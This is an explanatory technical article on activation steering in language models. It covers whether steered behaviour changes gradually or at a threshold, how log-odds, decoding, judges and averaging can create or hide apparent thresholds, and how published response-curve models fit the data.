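# Does steering change a language model's behavior gradually or at a threshold?

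## What activation steering does and what "gradual" and "threshold" can mean

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its internal numerical state as it processes text. The experimenter picks a direction in that state that corresponds to some trait, such as flattery or refusal, and adds a multiple of it, leaving the model's weights and the prompt unchanged. A small multiple barely changes the output, and a very large one reduces it to repetition or nonsense. Between these extremes, the trait may appear by degrees, or it may stay absent up to some point and then take over.

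### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, like the words the user typed, so changing one token can alter every later step.

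The model represents each token as a long vector of numbers that passes through the layers in order. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum. It starts as a plain encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while the feed-forward layers between them process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

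### The steering edit

Layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add to it too. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a steering vector. Adding a vector for weddings to the older model GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

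A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that matched the behavior and the other with the opposite letter, so most of what the two had in common cancelled out. This is the difference of means:

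v = (mean activation on positive examples) − (mean activation on negative examples)

The edit is one addition, h ← h + αv, where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behavior.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, built a steering vector for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 24 layers and a residual stream of 896 numbers per token. Jones took eight philosophical sentences ("Is there something it is like to be me?") and eight neutral ones ("The package weighs two kilograms."), recorded the residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of each, and subtracted the neutral mean from the philosophical mean. The resulting vector had length 8.1, while a typical residual vector at that layer has length 189. Jones then scaled it up to length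 189, so a strength of 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long as a typical residual vector, and a strength of about 0.043 adds the original difference between the two means. Other experimenters leave the vector at its raw length or scale it to length one, so the same strength can add different amounts in different studies.

The experimenter also has to choose which layer and which tokens to apply the vector to. Middle layers usually work best. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors. The choice of tokens matters at least as much. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares four options. For a Llama model, the largest strength used was 3 when the vector was added to every token, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 80 for either the last prompt token alone or the output tokens alone.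 Any threshold in strength therefore depends on the whole set-up, not just the vector.

Doubling α doubles the size of the edit, but the later layers need not respond in proportion. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, points out that the normalization steps and feed-forward layers after the edit are all non-linear. Only the last step is simple, because the logarithms of the probabilities depend linearly on the final vector, up to a constant that all tokens share. Whether a steered behavior grows smoothly therefore has to be measured.

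### Log-odds and the logistic curve

That last step also suggests measuring behavior in log-odds. If a behavior has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When a model has to choose between "Yes" and "No", the "Yes" score minus the "No" score in its final layer is exactly the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x back to a probability, and its graph is an S-shaped curve.

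| Log-odds | Probability | Gain over the row above, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | |
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 38.1 |
| +2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| +4 | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| +6 | 99.8% | 1.6 |

Suppose that each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the log-odds of some behavior, starting from −6. As the table shows, the gain in probability per unit still varies more than twentyfold. Measured in percentages, the behavior is almost absent at strength 1, still uncommon at strength 2, and then rises sharply between 2 and 4. The same data form a straight line in log-odds, with no threshold.

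In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over a moderate range of strengths. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived an S-shaped curve for a simplified model and saw mostly S-shaped curves in real ones.

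### Strength, tokens and turns

So far the horizontal axis has been the steering strength α, with the prompt and response length held fixed. One can also fix α and follow a single response token by token, or a conversation turn by turn. A threshold in one of these experiments does not imply a threshold in another.

A response can change abruptly along its length even if the behavior changes gradually with steering strength. Suppose that steering at a certain strength gives each new token a 1% chance of switching the text into the steered behavior, and that the text stays there once it has switched. A slightly higher strength raises the chance to 1.1%, so the change with strength is gradual. The average over many responses also changes smoothly along their length, with half of them switched by token 69 and 87% by token 200. But each individual response changes abruptly, at one token. Conversely,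 the behavior can rise steeply with strength without any response having a turning point along its length, if each response shows the behavior either from the first token or not at all.

Effects can build up over tokens because steering influences later text in more than one way. Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *One Token Can Be Enough* that later tokens attend to the representations that steering has modified, and that the tokens written under steering become part of the context. Both can still influence the text after the experimenter stops steering. The strength needed to flip a behavior can also depend on how many tokens one waits for the change, so Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, treats strength and response length as separate coordinates when measuring what a flip requires.

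Turns differ from tokens because the user writes something between replies, and those words can weaken or strengthen the steered behavior. A model's behavior can also change over a conversation without steering. In a related, controlled setting, Bigelow and colleagues steered a model while its context held up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges. The exchanges all showed the same persona, though real conversations are seldom that consistent. The effects of context and steering added together in log-odds, so with stronger steering, the persona took over after fewer exchanges.

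### A steep curve, a commitment and a switch

The gradual hypothesis has a more exact form called integration, in which each further token or unit of evidence adds to the effect of the earlier ones. People contrast this with "a threshold", but they use that word for at least three different things, one of which is compatible with integration.

A threshold can be compatible with gradual change if the response follows a steep but smooth curve, which can look like a step when steering strength is tested at only a few values. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent short and long time horizons, raised the steering strength from zero to one in ten steps and fitted a logistic curve for each model, condition and layer. Across 468 fits, the median R², the share of variation that the curve accounts for, was 0.99999. The curves differed in their midpoints, which the study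 calls thresholds, and in their steepness, which rose with the depth of the layer in all fourteen combinations of model and condition. The study measured the output of a probe, a small classifier on the model's last layer, rather than text that the model wrote, which probably helps explain why the fits are so good.

Plotting log-odds at smaller steps in steering strength distinguishes a steep curve from a real break. Under simple addition, the change per step should shrink as the steps get smaller. If the log-odds still jump between neighboring strengths, however close together they are, simple addition doesn't fully explain the change.

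A commitment, by contrast, comes from how text is generated. The model may give "Yes" 51% and "No" 49%, but the software has to append one of them, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. Probabilities that change smoothly with steering strength therefore produce text that gives entirely one answer or the other. Greedy decoding makes the switch sharper because the most likely token changes at the exact strength where two candidates tie. Experimenters still have a good reason to use it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses greedy decoding to ensure that any difference between outputs comes from α rather than random sampling.

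Under commitment, repeated samples at one strength fall into two groups with few cases in between, and within a response the log-odds of the behavior jump right after a particular token. The decisive test is to replace that token by hand while keeping the strength fixed. If the rest of the response switches to the other group, the effect depended on that token. Under integration, replacing any one token should remove only its small share of the total effect.

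The strongest meaning of "threshold" is a switch with two stable states. Such a system shows hysteresis, which means that after a push reaches the level that switches it on, it stays on when the push falls back below that level. A light switch behaves this way, and so does a magnet that keeps its direction after the outside field weakens. The same push can therefore leave the system in either state, depending on its history.

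Hysteresis requires memory, and a typical language model retains information about past steering only in its context, meaning the tokens already written and the vectors stored for them, which attention reads. An ordinary strength sweep restarts from the same prompt at every value of α, which discards that information, so it cannot detect hysteresis. To test for it, the experimenter has to raise the strength until the behavior appears, keep the text, then lower the strength and see whether the behavior disappears at a lower value than where it appeared.

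A gap between the path up and the path down does not by itself show that a system has two stable states, because slow integration also produces a gap. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows this in agents with an added variable for mood. With no memory in the variable, the path down and the path back coincided. With simple persistence, where the variable lags behind its input, the area between the two paths was 4.36, and versions with added momentum reached 6.85 and 21.19. Holding the strength at the lower value distinguishes a lag from a two-state switch, because a lagging effect fades while a switch stays on. An integrator that never leaks would also hold its level, but it can rest at any level, whereas a two-state system left halfway moves to one end or the other.

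A language model can have two stable states in one special arrangement. Jones proved that two different repeating loops, both stable, coexist at a single setting of steering strength and temperature (how sharply the model favors its likeliest tokens). That system feeds a weighted average of all possible next tokens back into a fixed slot instead of appending one chosen token to a growing text, and Jones states that ordinary generation is a different system. In ordinary generation, the text already written can make a model look as if it has switched between stable states. Liu reports that a single neuron in the model Qwen3-4B changes the output from English to Chinese when pushed hard enough. Chinese text makes more Chinese text likely, so the output could stay Chinese after the push ends, even if nothing inside the model has two stable states.

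### Why the answer matters

People who test models want to forecast large effects from small ones. Suppose an unwanted behavior has probabilities of 0.09%, 0.25% and 0.67% at three equally spaced steering strengths. In log-odds these are −7, −6 and −5, and if each further step also adds 1, the behavior will reach 50% after five more steps and 98% after nine. A tester could predict this from measurements where the behavior almost never occurs. Bigelow and colleagues argue that such forecasts matter for safety, since a model's behavior may change dramatically once context or steering passes a certain point. If the model commits at a single token, the same measurements can still predict how often the behavior will appear over many responses, but not whether it will appear in the next one. With a two-state switch, measurements below the switching point may not show where it is, and lowering the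 strength afterwards may not undo the change.

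## Choosing a measurement that does not create or hide a threshold

A forecast of large steering effects from small ones depends on which quantity you extrapolate. Experimenters record the effect of steering in at least five ways, including log-odds and probability.

### Five readouts of one change

For questions with two fixed answers, the most fine-grained measure is the log-odds of one answer against the other. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) call it the "logit difference" in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier reported the probability of the answer that matches the behavior. Both measures rank results the same way, but Tan and colleagues expected the logit difference to change more linearly with the activations. A coarser measure records only which answer is more likely. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute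 Steering of LLMs* (2026), for instance, counts how often the answer that matches the behavior gets the higher score.

Open-ended text has no fixed pair of answers, so experimenters usually pass it to a judge, a second language model that returns a yes/no label or a graded score. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses the change in probability for two-choice questions and a judge's trait score for open-ended text.

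Take an invented prompt whose log-odds of "Yes" against "No" start at −4 and rise by exactly 1 per unit of steering strength:

| Strength | Log-odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | No |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | No |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | No |
| 3.9 | −0.1 | 47.5% | No |
| 4.1 | +0.1 | 52.5% | Yes |
| 5 | +1 | 73.1% | Yes |
| 6 | +2 | 88.1% | Yes |
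| 8 | +4 | 98.2% | Yes |

An experimenter who records only the most likely answer will report a threshold at strength 4. The text does change there, but the model's preference changes no faster there than at other strengths. If a judge labels many answers yes or no, the average label follows the probability column when the experimenter samples the answers, and the last column when the experimenter uses greedy decoding. A graded score adds intermediate values only if some answers show the behavior partially.

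Text can hide a large shift in practice too. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered a model toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But at the token that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. Short-sighted words therefore had more than half of the probability, whereas without steering none of the ten most likely tokens was clearly short-sighted.

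Researchers had the same dispute about model size. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because of all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, while token probabilities improve smoothly. But a continuous measure doesn't always remove the threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

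That result is weaker evidence of a real break than it may seem, because both continuous measures use probabilities, which curve even when log-odds change linearly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard, looking for jumps that occur together in several continuous measures. By the same standard, a threshold in steering is more credible if it appears in the log-odds as well as in the text.

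### The floor in sampled text

Sampled text can miss a change that is well under way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probabilities of a concept's tokens can rise while those tokens are still too rare to turn up in samples. A curve based on a judge's labels of the samples then stays flat at first and climbs late. In their own experiments, they collected 384 labels per strength by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and having a judge label whether the concept was present in each completion.

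This floor effect can be strong. Suppose steering raises the chance that a completion shows the concept from 0.001% to 0.1%. That is a gain of 4.6 in log-odds, as large as the move from 1% to 50%, yet all 384 labels will still be "no" about two times in three. A second push of the same size in log-odds raises the chance to 9%, and about 35 labels turn positive. The curve of judged labels therefore shows a threshold between the two pushes, even though both changed the log-odds equally. Collecting more samples lowers the floor slowly, because finding a concept that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as many completions.

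A judge with loose instructions makes the opposite error. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the small model Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the judged curve rose early, dipped, and rose again. They traced the early spike to completions with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge accepted because its instructions allowed any word linked to the concept. A stricter prompt, with examples of near misses, removed most of the spike. They doubt that graded scores alone would have solved the problem, because loosely related words could still earn partial credit.

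An effect on the log-odds between two answer letters may not carry over to free text, so log-odds may not be a good replacement for the judge, despite the judge's faults. Pres and colleagues steered a model toward corrigibility, here a willingness to let people change it, and asked whether it would authorize a more formal tone. It chose to authorize the change when given options A and B, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

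Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared the two formats across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the steering strengths on two-choice questions, froze them, and then had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts per behavior. A judge that did not know the model or the steering condition scored every answer from 0 to 4. The mean scores were:

| Behavior | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
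|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy scores follow the expected order. Steering toward refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and steering in either direction raised the hallucination score. Three points per behavior are too few to show the shape of a curve, and Raj did not check the judge against human raters. Still, a response curve measured from answer letters clearly cannot replace one measured from free text.

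### What an average over prompts hides

Most published response curves are averages over many prompts, and these can hide abrupt changes just as averages over responses can. The following example is again illustrative. Each prompt gains 1 in log-odds per unit of strength, as before, but the baselines now vary around −4 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Under greedy decoding, a prompt that starts at −4 flips at strength 4, and one that starts at −2.5 flips at 2.5. Every prompt flips abruptly. The share that has flipped by strength s is Φ((s − 4)/1.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

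| Strength | Share of prompts that have flipped | Probability of "Yes" for one prompt that starts at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 98.2% |

The two curves never differ by more than three percentage points, although one comes from many sudden flips and the other from a single prompt that changes gradually. A smooth average therefore cannot show that individual generations change gradually. This limits the conclusions we can draw from any model fitted to averages, including the belief dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in training, with gradual curves across a population of models and two-peaked results across individual training runs.

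Averaging log-odds is better, since the average of straight lines is a straight line. But it still hides how much the prompts differ, and any average can create or hide a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if easy cases get worse or level off while hard ones improve, the total can stay flat and then suddenly rise. The same could happen under steering if some prompts move toward the behavior and others move away from it.

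### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering pushes the model away from the intended behavior on many prompts. Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets in two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. In some datasets, the slopes for individual prompts formed a single cluster. Two clusters were more common in datasets with weak average effects, and sometimes one of them was negative, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the behavior on those prompts. In several datasets this happened on almost half of the prompts.

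The answer format was part of the reason. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer labels when they built the vectors, but steering still worked better in some datasets when the answer matching the behavior was "A" and in others when it was "B". Averaging over such a dataset mixes groups of prompts that respond differently for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes of unreliable steering in 36 datasets. For each dataset, they built a vector for Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with strength 1, and compared the logit difference with and without steering on 500 other questions. They repeated this with seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven versions raised the average logit difference, but on about a third of the test questions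 it moved in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis and the longer version of the study, breaks these figures down. Depending on the type of training prompt, steering made the intended behavior less likely on 29% to 43% of all test questions. In the six most steerable datasets, the mean gain was 2.12 to 3.15, enough to multiply the odds of the behavior by 8 to 23, but steering still made the behavior less likely on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. In the six least steerable datasets, it did so on about half of the questions, and the mean effect was negative for some prompt types.

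Braun attributes much of this to averaging. When the 250 activation differences averaged to make a vector point in many directions, they largely cancel, and their mean fits few of them well. Steering had larger effects on datasets whose differences pointed in more similar directions, and it shifted fewer answers the wrong way.

The study tested one older model on multiple-choice questions, and its figures for prompts that moved away from the behavior come from a single steering strength. It therefore shows that prompts respond differently to steering, but not that any of them has a threshold. Those differences still affect how to read a sweep across strengths. If no prompt shows the behavior at first and a third of them move away from it at every strength, at most two-thirds can ever show it. On a curve averaged across prompts, that limit could be mistaken for saturation.

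### When the text falls apart

A behavior score can also drop because the output has stopped making sense. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted S-shaped curves to models' behavior scores in ordinary chat and in a tool-using agent set-up, and compared the steering strengths at which the effect was half complete. For OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the score rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43. The share of coherent outputs had already fallen to 23% at strength 30 and was 1% at strength 43.

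The fitting procedure treated the breakdown as a descending response curve and placed its midpoint at 37.1, a steering strength Pinto had never tested. The agent needed 20.4 units more steering than the chat model according to that midpoint, but 3.6 units less according to the point where the measured response crossed one half. Pinto accepted neither number and excluded the case from the main conclusions.

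Two-choice readouts can miss such a breakdown entirely, because they compare two tokens even when the model puts nearly all its probability on others. In Raj's open-ended test, 12 of 288 matched sets of answers contained at least one that was unfinished at 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at steering strengths that had kept accuracy losses within set limits on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

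### A measurement checklist

- Record log-odds and judged text at the same strengths. If the text jumps while the log-odds run straight, suspect the decoding, the floor or the judge before the model.
- Plot a curve for each prompt before averaging, and count the prompts that move the wrong way.
- Draw several samples per prompt, with and without steering. Unsteered answers also differ from one another, and *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which disturbs models with inserted text, subtracts this "stochastic floor" from the rate of change it observes. Zero positives in 32 samples is still compatible with a true rate of about 9%.
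- Report the spread as well as the mean. On a scale from 0 to 4, a mean of 2 can come from answers that all show half the behavior or from an even split between none and all of it.
- Score coherence separately at every strength, so that a breakdown in the text does not count as a change in the behavior.

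## Sweeping the strength and fitting the response curve

In a strength sweep, the experimenter steers the same prompts at many strengths and plots the measured behavior against strength. The resulting response curve is often S-shaped, and two groups have explained why. Bigelow and colleagues model the log-odds as a sum of influences, including steering and the examples in the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues start from the probabilities of single tokens. In both accounts, the behavior can seem to switch on suddenly even though the underlying quantities change continuously.

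### Running a sweep

Before the sweep, experimenters fix the steering vector, the prompts, the decoding method, and the layer and tokens to edit. They usually choose the layer with a small pilot. Bigelow and colleagues tried every second layer at strengths −1, 0 and 1, and found that steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. They ran the main sweep only at those layers, using 33 strengths: −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, plus ±1.5, ±2, ±2.5, ±3, ±5 and ±10.

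A sweep that covers only one side of the rise does not show where the midpoint is. Pinto fits a curve only if the sweep has at least five strengths, covers at least a fourfold range and includes strengths on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of 25 sweeps in the raw data from Pinto's earlier study met all three conditions.

A sweep also needs a control, since any large enough edit changes a model's output. The usual control is a random vector of the same length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested whether vectors for critical roles make models less sycophantic and compared them with ten random vectors. In Gemma, the curve for the critical roles was outside the range of the random vectors' curves by strength 1,000 and farthest from it at 2,000. In Qwen, the curves were steeper, and some conditions had already degraded at strength 500.

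A large edit can also force one answer label, whatever that label stands for. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sweep in which the effect was already saturated at the weakest nonzero strength. Steering flipped the model's decision in 78% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% to 30% for a random vector of the same length. Experimenters often swap the labels on half of the prompts so that a preference for "A" does not look like a preference for one of the options. But a vector that forces "A" then pushes half of the decisions one way and half the other, so the effects cancel in the average. Plotting the two label orders separately reveals the forced label.

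The last step is to fit a curve to the points, most often a logistic one:

response = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₅₀)))

Here s is the strength, s₅₀ the midpoint and k the steepness. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the curve is a straight line in log-odds, which starts at −k·s₅₀ at zero strength and rises by k per unit of strength. The midpoint is therefore the distance from the starting log-odds up to zero, divided by k. The log-odds rise at the same rate on both sides of the midpoint, even though people often call it the threshold. If two models have the same k, the one that starts with a lower probability of the behavior has a higher midpoint.

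### Steering and examples in one sum

Bigelow and colleagues derive the straight line from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. They treat a model's answers as the result of its "belief" in one of two concepts: a target persona c, or its complement c′, meaning any behavior that does not fit the persona. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

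The left side is the log-odds of the persona. The first term on the right is the starting log-odds, and the second is the evidence in the prompt.

That evidence consists of question-and-answer examples that all show the persona's answer. Each example counts against c′ and none counts against c, but later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, so the total grows more slowly than N, the number of examples. Earlier studies of long prompts found that the part of a model's loss that examples can remove shrinks as a power law, A/n^α for the nth example. Summing this over N examples gives roughly A/(1 − α) · N^(1−α). If α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues use α for this exponent and m for the steering strength.

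Bigelow and colleagues base the steering term on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, with the directions of different concepts close to perpendicular. If a logistic classifier can detect a concept from its direction d, the log-odds of the concept rise in proportion to how much of d the activations contain. Adding m·d to the activations therefore raises the log-odds by a·m, where a is the squared length of d. This increase is the same for every prompt, so they describe steering as a change in the starting belief rather than as extra evidence.

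Together, the terms give

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

p = σ(log-odds)

where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the examples, and σ is the logistic function. (Some equations in the paper have a minus sign inside σ. That suits the mirrored function 1/(1 + e^x), which its appendix uses, but with the usual logistic function the sign is plus.) A real steering vector only approximates the true direction, so they fit a to the data along with b, γ and α.

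If the sum is right, steering should raise the log-odds by the same amount whether the prompt holds two examples or a hundred. If steering instead made each example count for more, its effect in log-odds would grow with the number of examples, N.

### The crossover point

The persona becomes more likely than its alternative when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which this happens:

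N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Take the illustrative values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.5. The crossover point is then (6 − 2m)², which is 36 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. At strength 3 it is zero, because steering alone brings the probability to 50%. The probabilities of the persona's answer are:

| Examples in the prompt | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
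|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 64 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The formula is smooth, but the table has a region where the persona is rare and a region where it dominates, with a band between them. Crossing that band, from 12% to 88%, takes a gain of only 4 in log-odds, which is two units of strength in this example and would be 0.4 units if a were 10. Bigelow and colleagues found such a boundary when they mapped behavior against strength and number of examples, and they call the two regions phases. The effect of a given increase in strength depends on how close the model already is to the boundary. Two units raise the probability from 12% to 88% with 16 examples, but only from 0.2% to 12% with none.

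The logarithmic axis usually used for the number of examples makes the change look even more sudden, because each equal step doubles the number of examples and later doublings add more evidence. Here, going from 1 to 2 examples adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 32 to 64 adds 2.3.

The crossover formula also magnifies errors. Its outer exponent is 2 in this example, so a 10% error in b, such as estimating −6.6 when it is really −6, produces a 21% error in the predicted crossover, which becomes about 44 examples instead of 36. The crossover error would be larger if the evidence grew more slowly with N.

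### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five persona datasets. Three cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only favored "Yes" would not make the persona's answer more likely on average.

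They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. For every combination of length and strength, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They then fitted the four constants to 725 of these averages for each model and dataset, using 29 of the 33 strengths. To test the fit, they left out up to three neighboring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. The correlations between predicted and measured values were:

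| Test | Probabilities at held-out strengths | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Traits that start out likely, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | not reported |
| Sentiment task with three swapped labels | 0.96 | not reported |

The larger Llama model needed only a few examples before its answers matched a persona, but the same formula fitted it.

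These are strong results for four constants, but the test is easier than it sounds. The held-out strengths nearly always fell between fitted strengths, so most of the predictions interpolate on a smooth surface and don't show that measurements at weak strengths can predict the effect of much stronger ones. Much of the surface is also close to 100%, where almost any S-curve fits well. The crossover correlations are more informative because they test where the boundary lies.

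The S-curve held over a limited range of strengths, from −3 to 3 on the dark-triad personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 on the other two. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concepts non-linearly or not at all, or that their method of building vectors does not suit it.

The fits support the claim that the two effects add more than they support the interpretation in terms of belief. Without the Bayesian interpretation, the formula is a logistic regression with two inputs, and any mechanism that adds the two effects in log-odds would fit equally well. One of the paper's results is also hard to reconcile with a single fixed direction for belief. When Bigelow and colleagues computed a psychopathy vector from prompts that already contained an example, it pointed in a sharply different direction from the original vector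 and had a weaker effect at the same vector length.

The formula treats every concept as a choice between itself and its complement. The sentiment task had three labels, but even it measured only whether the answer followed the swapped labels. *Stories in Space* (2026) uses probes to track a model's belief in several concepts through a story. The effects of steering varied systematically with strength there too, but steering toward sadness also changed the belief in anger. Those two directions are evidently not as independent as the derivation requires.

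### From single tokens to an S-curve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the S-curve by how the softmax turns scores into probabilities, without appealing to beliefs. They analyze a simple model whose vocabulary is split into equal groups of tokens, one per concept. Every prompt contains tokens from a single concept, and the probability of a next token depends only on whether it belongs to that concept. The model has no attention or normalization. It stores one unconstrained vector per prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to get the scores. They assume that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

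In this model, steering with strength α (here the strength again, not an exponent) changes the probability of token z to

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in prompts that show the concept, minus its average in the contrasting prompts. Steering thus multiplies each probability by e^(αM), and the softmax rescales the results so that they add up to one. Tokens of the target concept have a positive M. All others have an M of zero or less.

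Suppose, as an invented example, that a model can continue a sentence with "okay" (M = 0), "cruel" (M = 2) or "murderous" (M = 3), and that the target concept is evil:

| Strength | "okay" | "cruel" | "murderous" | Concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 91.3% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 28.2% | 20.8% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 30.7% | 61.7% | 92.5% |
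| 4 | 0.5% | 15.4% | 84.1% | 99.5% |

"Cruel" belongs to the target concept, but its probability rises and then falls because "murderous" has a larger M and overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token behaves this way except those with the highest M, which only rise, and those with the lowest, which only fall. Tokens outside the concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. Each peak's position also depends on the prompt, which is a reason to expect that no single strength is best for all prompts.

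The concept's total probability keeps rising. It equals σ(r + ν(α)), where r is the concept's starting log-odds and ν(α) is the gain from steering. The paper writes this with tanh, the logistic function rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The gain grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, with each token weighted by its current probability. As "murderous" takes up more of the concept's probability, the average inside the concept climbs from 2.1 toward 3. The four steps in the table therefore add 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.8 to the log-odds, so the curve is S-shaped but only roughly logistic.

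With a single token on each side, these averages cannot change, so the log-odds follow an exactly straight line. Bigelow and colleagues found the same line for "Yes" against "No", but the simple model cannot explain their result. In that model every token has a fixed M, so steering would favor "Yes" on every question or on none. The persona vector raised "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, so later layers must combine the vector with the content of the question.

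### The cost of steering and its limit

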